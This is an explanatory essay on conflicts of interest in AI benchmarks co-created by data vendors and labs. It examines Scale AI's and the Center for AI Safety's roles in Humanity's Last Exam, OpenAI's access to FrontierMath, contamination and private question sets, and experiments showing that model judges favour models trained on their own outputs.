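# Conflicts of interest when data vendors and AI labs co-create benchmarks

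## What is a conflict of interest in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. A mathematics benchmark, for instance, might consist of 300 problems and a program that checks each answer, so a model's score is the share of problems it gets right. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. The companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, are called labs. Labs buy training material from data vendors, companies that pay people, often experts, to write or grade it. Data vendors and research groups commissioned by labs make some of the hardest benchmarks, so the people who make a test can have a stake in how the models score.

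People outside research also rely on benchmark scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, say that benchmark users include managers who choose which model to deploy, regulators who judge whether a system is ready for use, and journalists who report on AI progress. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies and found that companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will also help determine which general-purpose models count as posing a systemic risk.

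Few of these readers can check a score themselves. Eriksson and colleagues discuss a study in which only four of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

### Two expert benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers over a hundred academic subjects in 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a data vendor, made the benchmark. They described it first in a preprint by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, and then in *Nature*, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, sent in questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice and the others ask for a short exact answer; 14% include an image that the model has to interpret.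 Contributors had to test each question on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could submit it only if the models failed (for multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess). Expert reviewers then chose from the submitted questions. For the scores in the *Nature* paper, the makers used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each response with the stored answer.

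FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four levels of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. The original set had 350 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed another 12. Of the remaining 338, 12 are public. A model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits its answer as a small Python function. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none.

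Questions at this level are expensive because few people can write or check them. HLE offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. More than 70,000 attempts to stump the models produced about 13,000 submissions for reviewers to read. Even after that review and two audits in which students worked through samples of 200 questions, HLE estimates that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set.

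A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat in 2025 and offered them travel stipends. This work needs funding, and Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. A university or a charity could have paid instead, but labs and their suppliers have a more pressing reason to, because they need hard questions to see whether their own models are improving.

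### Contamination and held-out questions

A language model learns from vast amounts of text and can memorise parts of it. If test questions or answers enter its training data, its score overstates its ability, a problem known as contamination. One of HLE's sample questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that cannot work out the anatomy can still give the right number if it memorised the answer in training, and it gets the same credit as a model that can. One memorised answer adds 0.04 percentage points to a score on HLE, and 2.4 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where Epoch AI now scores models on 41 private problems.

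Memorised answers inflate scores most on hard benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the questions without memorised answers, and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over the questions it could and could not solve. Its score is then *p* + *c*(1 − *p*), and the second term is the inflation. With a tenth of the answers memorised, a model that can solve 90% of the questions gains one percentage point, while a model that can solve 5% gains 9.5 points, which nearly triples its score.

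Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised the older problems with their solutions.

The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning questions whose text, answers or both the makers withhold from the labs. HLE's makers published all 2,500 questions with their answers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released afterwards separately, because their developers had access to the questions. HLE's makers also keep a private set, withholding both text and answers, to catch models that do suspiciously better on the public questions. Epoch AI withholds both for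 nearly all of FrontierMath, but OpenAI has many of the problems and solutions under its contract. This is privileged access, meaning that one lab has questions or answers that its competitors do not.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret stops labs from training on them, but it also stops outside readers from inspecting them, so readers have to trust whoever keeps the questions. In June 2026, Epoch AI dealt with errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and hardly anyone outside the project had been in a position to notice them. The more a benchmark relies on secrecy to prevent contamination, the more its credibility depends on the people who run it, and the more their other interests matter.

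### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as income, could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if he calls every foul correctly.

Bias, by contrast, is a fault in the result, a systematic error in the scores of some or all models. It can arise without a conflict of interest. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men and about Western places. This imbalance distorts scores even if nobody profits from it. Misconduct is a fault in what somebody did, such as breaking an agreement or misreporting a result.

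Conflicts of interest are easily confused with misconduct. Branford and Kraft treat two episodes together as examples of gaming. The first concerns Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that its results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If his account is right, that was misconduct. The second concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, and Epoch AI made clear only in a later statement that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions. The established facts in this case are an arrangement and its late disclosure, and they do not include a doctored score. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".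 This seems too strong, since a conflict is a reason to trust a score less and ask for a check, which may find nothing wrong. They argue more convincingly that harm can grow out of normal, individually defensible practices with no explicit wrongdoing. They also concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove, which is a good reason to examine the arrangements themselves, since these are easier to establish than anyone's intentions.

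On so broad a definition, everybody has a conflict. Academics want citations, and a non-profit wants its benchmark to become famous. A reader can therefore conclude little from the presence of a conflict alone. How worrying it is depends on how large the interest is, how much room there is for judgement, and whether anyone else can repeat the work. Deciding which questions to include, which models to test and under what settings leaves a good deal of room for judgement, while checking a number against a stored answer leaves almost none.

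### Who holds which role

Making and running a benchmark involves several jobs, and a single organisation can hold more than one of them, so "Who made the benchmark?" is too coarse a question. The funder can decline to pay for the next edition. The question writers, and the organisers who select their work, determine the subjects and the difficulty. The owner of the questions decides who may see them. Whoever holds the answers could leak them, and an organisation that also builds models could train on them.

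The scorer sets the conditions of the test, which can affect a model's score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, though not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives eight, or 17%. Both figures are accurate, and the scorer has to choose which to report. The publisher of the ranking decides which models appear on it. A company that sells to the tested labs depends on them for income, and a lab that competes has its own model in the ranking.

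The table places five organisations in these roles. A dash means that there is no clear public evidence of the role.

| Role | Scale AI | Center for AI Safety | Epoch AI | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | HLE, jointly | HLE, jointly | – | FrontierMath | – |
| Question writer | Co-organiser of HLE; outside experts wrote the questions | Co-organiser of HLE; outside experts wrote the questions | Organiser of FrontierMath, with outside mathematicians | – | – |
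| Owner of the questions | Open release (HLE public set) | Open release (HLE public set) | – | The 300 FrontierMath problems it first commissioned | – |
| Holder of withheld answers | HLE private set, as co-organiser | HLE private set, as co-organiser | All of FrontierMath | Most of FrontierMath | – |
| Scorer | HLE | HLE | FrontierMath | Its own models | Its own models |
| Publisher of the ranking | HLE, on its own website | HLE, on the exam's website | FrontierMath | – | – |
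| Seller to the tested labs | Expert training data | – | Commissioned benchmarks and evaluations | – | – |
| Contestant | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Many of these overlaps are harmless. A teacher can write and mark the same exam without causing concern because she gains nothing if one pupil beats another. An overlap is concerning when someone whose job requires judgement also has a reason to want a particular result. Scale AI, for example, publishes a ranking of models built by the kind of company it sells to. In June 2025, HLE was listed first among the leaderboards on Scale AI's website, and both OpenAI and Google had featured the exam in reports on their own models, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

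Epoch AI has AI labs as customers, though it is not a data vendor in the usual sense. It offers to design benchmarks for clients, and its *Work with our experts* gives FrontierMath as the example. The engagements listed in its *Our funding* include a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data with OpenAI and a 2026 evaluation of a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath. Two labs that compete on the benchmark therefore both do business with the organisation that scores them. This might offset any incentive to favour one lab over the other, but it would not remove their shared interest in flattering scores.

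OpenAI is the only organisation in the table that both competes on a benchmark and holds its answers. It is also that benchmark's funder and one of its owners. Meta's column is misleadingly empty because the table leaves out which organisations own stakes in others. In 2025 Meta, also a contestant, bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that ranks Meta's competitors.

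## What roles did Scale AI play in Humanity's Last Exam?

Scale AI took part in every stage of HLE, from paying for questions to publishing scores, and shared most of the work with the Center for AI Safety. The author contributions statement in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* credits both organisations with designing the exam, running the website that collected the questions, and providing the money, computing and reviewers. Phan and colleagues list an organising team of 22, with 12 people from Scale AI and ten from the Center for AI Safety. The three senior authors were Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive at the time, Summer Yue, its director of research, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. It is often unclear which organisation made a given decision, but Scale AI's role is distinct at some steps.

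### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety called for questions on 16 September 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* attributes the timing to a new OpenAI model that had scored close to the maximum on all the most popular benchmarks a week earlier. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) introduced the company's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), a research group that develops ways to test leading models. Contributors had until 1 November, and the organisers wanted at least 1,000 questions.

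Scale AI appears to have paid the $500,000 in prizes. The Deccan Herald (2024), which carried a Reuters report on the launch, describes them as "sponsored by Scale AI". The *Nature* paper credits both Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety with funding the project, so the Center may have met other costs. The organisers chose the winners together. Paying for questions gave Scale AI little control over their content, since outside contributors picked their own topics.

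The organisers then automatically checked each question against leading models, including GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. They chose these models and paid to run them, and their choice can affect later comparisons between models. Fewer than one in five of about 70,000 attempts passed the check.

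Scale AI's business contributed most directly to the expert review. The company says on its HLE leaderboard that it trained reviewers from Outlier, its platform for recruiting experts to work on training data. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. The reviewers graded it against a rubric and suggested improvements to its author, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. About 6,000 candidate questions remained after this round. In the second round, the organisers, along with reviewers they had trained, approved the final questions and kept some as a private set.

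Outlier was a sensible source of reviewers, since few other organisations could have found so many people with graduate degrees at short notice. But using it meant that people who do paid work on training data saw thousands of test questions, possibly including some that later went into the private set. If a reviewer later wrote similar questions for a lab, that lab's model would gain an advantage that is very hard to trace. There is no public evidence that this happened.

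Scale AI announced the results in early 2025, when the exam had 3,000 public questions and no model scored above 10%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 9.4%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46*. The organisers then spent about two months cleaning the exam. They removed errors that outsiders had reported and looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search. They checked these by hand and removed the ones whose answers were easy to find. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. Scale AI reports that the exam had 2,700 public questions before the last of this cleaning, and on 3 April 2025 it announced that the exam was final at 2,500.

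The official estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the stored answers is also linked to Scale AI. Phan and colleagues list the student auditors behind it as a separate group, but the *Nature* paper lists dozens of them under Scale AI. Scale AI may only have hired them for the task, but the 15.4% is still an in-house figure.

### The bug bounty and the FutureHouse audit

About a month after the release, the organisers opened a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report errors. It ran until 21 March 2025. Under the terms that Scale AI published, the two organisers alone decided whether a report was valid, how serious the error was and whether it earned a reward. They could reduce, refuse or revoke a reward at any time and for any reason. Participants had to report errors through a private form and give up their rights to the reports, and anyone who posted a question or an error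 publicly was disqualified. The organisers promised to publish a list of the bugs under review and those that qualified for payment.

Many of these terms seem to be adapted, with few changes, from a software company's scheme. For example, they exclude vulnerabilities in third-party systems, which an exam does not have. In software, keeping a fault secret protects users until the company fixes it. Secrecy is less useful for an exam, though it can keep public discussion of a question out of a model's training data. But the organisers had already published the questions with their answers, so a public complaint about one of them would have given the labs little that they could not already download.

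The rule giving the organisers sole discretion matters more for a conflict of interest than the confidentiality. A wrong answer in the answer key makes good models look weaker than they are, and Scale AI, one of the two organisations that decided which answers to correct, sells help for weak models. The organisers verified each report by hand and consulted the question's author where they thought it appropriate, but outsiders had no way to appeal. Outsiders could still publish their criticism outside the scheme if they were willing to forgo the reward.

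FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited part of Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It checked the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no image, using independent experts and Crow, its own AI agent for searching the scientific literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of incorrect or misleading answers at about 29% and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

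Ríos traces the errors to the way the organisers selected questions. If a contributor submits a wrong answer with a question, the automatic check marks even correct model responses as wrong, so the question passes. The check also rejects many good questions because a model can answer them. Reviewers spend only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder, and are unlikely to catch every wrong answer.

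The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions that FutureHouse had proposed, and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% if one expert's dissent was enough to count against a question, and they said that this rule was close to FutureHouse's method and the rate close to its figure. To show why a single reviewer might be wrong, they described several cases in which only one expert knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They also argued that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search would miss, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options.

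The point about multiple reviewers is persuasive and accounts for much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The point about laboratory experience helps the organisers less, because an outsider cannot tell whether an answer is right if it rests on one contributor's unpublished experiments. A model that gives a different answer may be better supported by the published evidence.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026 with a larger check of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and a further group of experts decided whether to keep it. Where a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections. The table shows the result beside the earlier estimates. Each of the three groups behind these estimates had some interest of its own.

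| Who checked | Questions | Result | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's organisers, final audit | Sample of 200 | 15.4% disagreement, as an estimate for the public set | Made the exam |
| HLE's organisers, in reply to FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry and health subset | 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenter is enough | Made the exam |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading | Used its own AI agent |
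| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 correct as they stood, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models |

The nearly three-quarters of HLE questions counted in the last row are not all necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues' 19 categories of defect include faulty notation and flaws in the explanation that accompanies an answer, and they classed a question as uncertain when they lacked the expertise or evidence to settle it. The effect on scores is a better guide to how much the errors matter. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. The errors therefore made models look weaker than they were. That doesn't show that anyone wanted the errors there, and the organisers had good reason to be embarrassed by them.

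### What Scale AI was selling

Scale AI's main product was training data. Sacra, an investment research firm, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere as labs that used the company for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade or compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Sacra puts the company's annualised revenue at $760 million in 2023 and its revenue at $950 million in 2024, when Scale AI began collecting questions for HLE. HLE's difficulty check included models from two of these customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

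Training data became more academic as models improved. In July 2025, Scale AI called itself one of the world's leading suppliers of training data and reported a marked increase in demand for PhD-level material in mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. HLE tests similar subjects at a similar level.

The company also sold evaluation. Contrary Research, another investment research source, lists three Scale AI product lines as of October 2025: Build AI (which includes the data business), Apply AI, and Evaluate AI. Evaluate AI gives customers access to Scale Evaluation, a product for model developers and the public sector. Scale AI's *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* describes the company as an evaluation partner for leading labs. It notes that data and computing are limited in the later stages of training, so developers have to decide which failures to work on first, and says evaluation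 can "guide targeted improvement efforts". A lab could therefore pay Scale AI both to identify its model's weaknesses and to supply data for improving the model.

HLE could do the first part of this job for free and in public. When the best models score below 10% on an exam of expert knowledge, their developers have a reason to buy expert data, which Scale AI sells. Yue made a similar connection at the release, saying that HLE "provides a roadmap for future research and development", though she didn't mention sales. Scale AI therefore has mixed motives, because even if the exam is perfectly accurate, the company stands to gain when models do badly on it.

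This interest in a hard exam with low scores doesn't by itself favour one lab over another, and it may change over time. Low scores help a data vendor at first, but later it needs its customers' scores to rise, because customers want to see that the data worked. A vendor might then prefer a test on which the kind of data it sells makes a visible difference.

HLE's difficulty is poor evidence of how much this interest shaped the exam. The Center for AI Safety had no training data to sell, and it also wanted a hard exam because the older ones had become too easy for models. An academic team with no commercial partner would probably have started from the same idea, though it might have had trouble finding half a million dollars for prizes. It is harder to say whether such a team would have corrected more errors before the release or reported the first scores more cautiously.

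Scale AI also had a strong reason to be fair, because it was trying to become an evaluator that governments trust and would lose a great deal if it were caught favouring a customer. It argues that the US government relies too much on labs to assess the risks of their own models, and proposes independent evaluation instead. In February 2025, shortly after HLE's release, it partnered with what is now the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop new methods for testing leading models.

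Scale AI's concern for its reputation is a stronger safeguard where outsiders can check the result. HLE's questions are public, so a rival could rerun the exam and expose an invented score. But outsiders could not easily have noticed if the organisers had rejected a valid error report or corrected some answers more slowly than others.

### The leaderboard and the private set

Scale AI's HLE leaderboard had 55 entries by autumn 2026, with scores from 2.7% to 54.8%. Scale AI calculates a 95% confidence interval for each score, which is a range that allows for chance. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. The top model scored 54.8%, give or take 1.9 points. The next five scored between 44.3% and 46.5% with overlapping ranges, so all five rank second. This method is more cautious than ranking models by their raw scores, and it leaves less room to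 present a small difference due to chance as a real lead.

The company also publishes its instructions to the models and to OpenAI's o3-mini, which marks the answers. It acknowledges that another judge or differently worded instructions could change the result in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number has to be. OpenAI's models are also among those being tested, which looks awkward, but the judge has a narrow task and outsiders can repeat the marking with another model.

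Scale AI also chooses how to rank the models. Each model must give a confidence level with its final answer, and Scale AI calculates the calibration error, which measures how far this confidence differs from the model's actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it gives 50% confidence. The company urges readers to pay attention to calibration error but ranks models by accuracy alone. In autumn 2026, the most accurate model had a calibration error of 39 and the second most accurate had 20, so ranking by calibration would have reversed their order.

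HLE was one of several Scale AI rankings. In September 2025 the company added SEAL Showdown, which relies on votes from users in more than 100 countries, as Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports. Running more rankings brings Scale AI more attention and gives it more to lose from a scandal.

The organisers keep a private set of questions to guard against memorised answers. Scale AI states that this set is used for periodic checks and describes the public and private questions as equal in quality and difficulty, so a higher score on the public questions would suggest that a model had been trained on them.

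A large gap between a model's public and private scores would suggest memorisation, but a small gap could be due to chance. If the private set had 500 questions and a model could answer 45% of either set, its two scores would still differ by up to about five percentage points in 19 out of 20 comparisons through chance alone. Comparing the scores would therefore miss a model that had memorised a few dozen public answers, but would probably detect one that had memorised several hundred.

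The organisers do not appear to have published any such comparison. In autumn 2026 the leaderboard still stated that Scale AI did not report results on the private set, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives scores only on the public questions. After the initial release, the organisers accepted thousands more submissions and used them to build a second private set, which they said they would use in future evaluations.

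There is a good reason to use the private questions sparingly. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers means sending the questions there, which makes the set a little less private each time. That would justify testing rarely, perhaps once a year, but it doesn't explain why no result had appeared some 20 months after the release. Meanwhile, in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an edition of the exam that it updates with corrections and new material, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Once labs can read those questions, the questions can no longer be used to test for memorisation.

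Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers ran the comparison and found nothing, found something and did not disclose it, or never ran it. A company whose customers appear on the leaderboard has a conflict of interest in disclosing such a finding, because reporting that a model had probably trained on the exam would mean accusing a client.

### Dan Hendrycks's advisory roles

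The Center for AI Safety sells no training data, but its director, Hendrycks, had ties to both Scale AI and a lab. He became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. He told Time that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024, after the deadline for HLE questions and before the exam's release, he also became an adviser to Scale AI. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that this role paid $12 a year, again with no equity.

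These terms remove the most obvious kind of conflict, because Hendrycks would not have become richer if xAI's models had done well on HLE or if Scale AI had sold more data. He has said he wanted such a role because he expected xAI to become a leading lab whatever he did, and preferred to be in a position to advise it on safety.

An adviser may also have interests that do not depend on pay. He may want to keep his access to a company, hesitate to embarrass people he works with, or learn things in confidence that he cannot use in public. Hendrycks's organisation had relied on Scale AI for reviewers and, it seems, for the prize money. He also helped to lead an exam with a private set of questions while he advised one of the labs that the exam was meant to measure. There is no sign that he passed anything on, and advising on safety is different from training a model to answer exam questions.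 But whatever he was paid, a rival lab could reasonably ask who had access to the private questions and what rules applied to them.

Hendrycks had already faced similar criticism in 2024, when he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while he was an investor in Gray Swan AI, which developed tools for auditing AI models. Critics alleged a conflict of interest because the bill would have required companies to use such tools. According to Goldman, he responded that he would give up his investment and continue as an unpaid adviser. He similarly gave up money from xAI and Scale AI while keeping his relationships with them.

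Musk may have had some influence on the exam itself. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a weak source, Hendrycks credited the idea to a conversation in which Musk dismissed the questions in MMLU, an older benchmark, as "undergrad level" and asked for ones that "a world-class expert could do". If so, the owner of a competing lab helped inspire the test, though a general wish for harder questions gives his models no obvious advantage. The *Nature* paper declares no competing interests, but a short note on these relationships would have let readers judge them.

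## Can a data vendor's benchmark favour its customers' models?

A data vendor's customers might score well on its benchmark because the data they bought improved their models, which would be a fair result. But the benchmark might also resemble that data, even if nobody cheated, and this would make their models look better than they are.

### How a benchmark could come to resemble the data

A vendor that writes thousands of chemistry problems for labs and then a chemistry exam will probably use similar kinds of problem in both. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives a related example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its operators released some of the users' conversations, and developers began to train on such conversations to raise their models' ratings. Bansal and Maini name Google's Gemma models as a case. They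 also cite studies in which models did well on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but much worse once researchers had altered the problems, because the models had partly learned the form of the test.

The same experts may write both a model's training data and the benchmark that tests it. *Silencer* (2025) finds that a language model scores too well on a benchmark it wrote itself, and traces the excess to the wording of the questions, their subject matter, and wrong answers in the answer key, with the wrong answers contributing most. A human expert could cause the same problem. If she misremembers a reaction mechanism, she may put the mistake into the training data and later into the answer key, and a model that learned the mistake from her will be marked correct for repeating it.

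Human graders' taste can also favour a customer's model. An annotator who has spent months writing example answers in a certain style may prefer answers in that style, and a model trained on her work will produce them.

Finally, benchmark organisers usually collect far more questions than they need, and any rule for discarding the extras can help some models more than others.

### The simulation by Bansal and Maini

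Bansal and Maini tested the effect of graders' taste by simulating two vendors that each sell training data and rank models. Both vendors act in good faith and give their customers no information about the test. The work first appeared as a blog post in November 2024, before HLE came out, and its main example was Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, which used private questions and expert graders.

Bansal and Maini used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of one vendor's annotators and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the other's. They chose these models because the two had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither vendor's annotators would be much more able than the other's. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small open model from Mistral on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new queries, and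 GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better. The published counts add up to 803 votes for each judge.

| Judge | Votes for the GPT-trained copy | Votes for the Claude-trained copy | Simulated Elo ratings (GPT-trained, Claude-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.68%) | 396 (49.32%) | 1003, 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.10%) | 489 (60.90%) | 959, 1040 |

To measure self-bias, Bansal and Maini compared the votes that a copy received from its own vendor's judge with the votes it received from the other judge:

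self-bias = (votes from own judge − votes from other judge) ÷ (votes from own judge + votes from other judge) × 100

For GPT-4o this gives (407 − 314) ÷ (407 + 314), or 12.90%. For Claude it gives (489 − 396) ÷ (489 + 396), or 10.51%.

Elo is a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The seven-point gap with GPT-4o as judge means almost even odds, while the 81-point gap with Claude as judge means the Claude-trained copy should win about 61% of the time. Each copy's rating was 44 points higher with its own vendor's judge than with the other. Bansal and Maini point out that developers publicly boast about leads of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena. The ratings add no new evidence, however, because they are the same votes on a different scale.

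### Problems with the simulation

The two self-bias figures, 12.90% for GPT-4o and 10.51% for Claude, both come from a single difference of 93 votes. Each judge cast 803 votes, all split between the same two copies. GPT-4o gave the GPT-trained copy 93 more votes than Claude did, so Claude must have given the Claude-trained copy 93 more votes than GPT-4o did. The percentages differ only because the formula divides 93 by each copy's total votes from both judges, which were 721 for the GPT-trained copy and 885 for the Claude-trained copy. Bansal and Maini suggest that the difference between the percentages may reflect differences in how the judges evaluate answers, but it can't, because any 93-vote gap with these totals would produce the same percentages.

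The experiment cannot show how much of the bias came from each judge, because nobody neutral judged the answers. If neutral readers would have split their votes evenly, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude's bias accounted for nearly the whole gap. If they would have preferred the Claude-trained copy 61% of the time, Claude was neutral and GPT-4o's bias accounted for all of it.

GPT-4o's votes on their own show no sign of favouritism. Its 407 votes are well within the range expected from chance, since 803 coin tosses would give between 374 and 429 heads about 19 times out of 20. But the gap between the judges was more than about 40 votes, which chance alone would rarely produce, so they really did differ.

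The two judges may also have differed in skill. If the Claude-trained copy gave better answers and GPT-4o often failed to pick them, GPT-4o's votes would be closer to an even split than Claude's, producing the gap even if neither judge favoured its own copy. The models' similar Chatbot Arena ratings don't rule this out, because they measure how much people like a model's answers, not how well it judges other models' answers.

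It is also unclear how much the result applies to human annotators. A language model writes in a fairly uniform style, while a vendor's many experts have different habits that should partly cancel out. The vendor's guidelines might make the experts more alike, however. The Mistral copies learned only from one vendor's answers, whereas a real lab can mix data from several vendors with its own. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates the effect of taste, although it also leaves out other ways a test can resemble training data.

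Bansal and Maini do not claim to have found Scale AI favouring anyone. In a note under their illustration of the problem, they write that they "don't see this effect in the current SEAL rankings". Maini also works for DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so he may have a conflict of interest himself. He discloses the affiliation, and anyone can redo the calculation from the published vote counts.

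### Later experiments with related judges

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment of the same kind. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies' answers to two standard sets of questions. Li and colleagues calculated a preference leakage score for each pair of judges. With simple votes, this score is the average of the two figures from Bansal and Maini's formula, so their 12.90% and 10.51% would become a score of 11.7%.

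| Pair of judges | Score with Mistral 7B | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is larger than in Bansal and Maini's simulation for two of the pairs and close to zero for the third. Every large score involves Gemini. Gemini may have unusual preferences, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, but not every judge seems to strongly favour the models trained on its answers.

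Like the self-bias formula, this score can't show which judge is biased. But Li and colleagues also used pairs of answers that people had already judged, which gave them the neutral verdict that Bansal and Maini lacked. In each pair, one answer came from a model that Li and colleagues treat as a related student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which learned from the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4's rate of mistakes in favour of these models was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of mistakes against them. This is better evidence of favouritism than the vote gap, because whenever GPT-4 wrongly chose one of these models' answers, people had preferred the other answer.

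Several of their results bear on what a vendor's data might do:

- The effect grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and there was no safe threshold below which it vanished. A lab that buys a tenth of its data from a vendor should therefore expect a smaller advantage than one that buys most of it there.
- It depended on the kind of data. When the models learned by imitating written answers, the score was 23.6%. When they learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers, it was only 5.2%. Vendors sell both kinds.
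- It weakened with distance. With a different judge from the same generation of the same family, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, and with a judge from an older generation it fell to 2.8%.

Style seems to explain much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were close to guessing when asked to recognise answers from the models they had helped to train, although a small classifier sorted the answers into their three groups with 82.4% accuracy. A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without identifying where it came from. If human graders are similar, their good faith does little to prevent this bias, as Bansal and Maini also argue.

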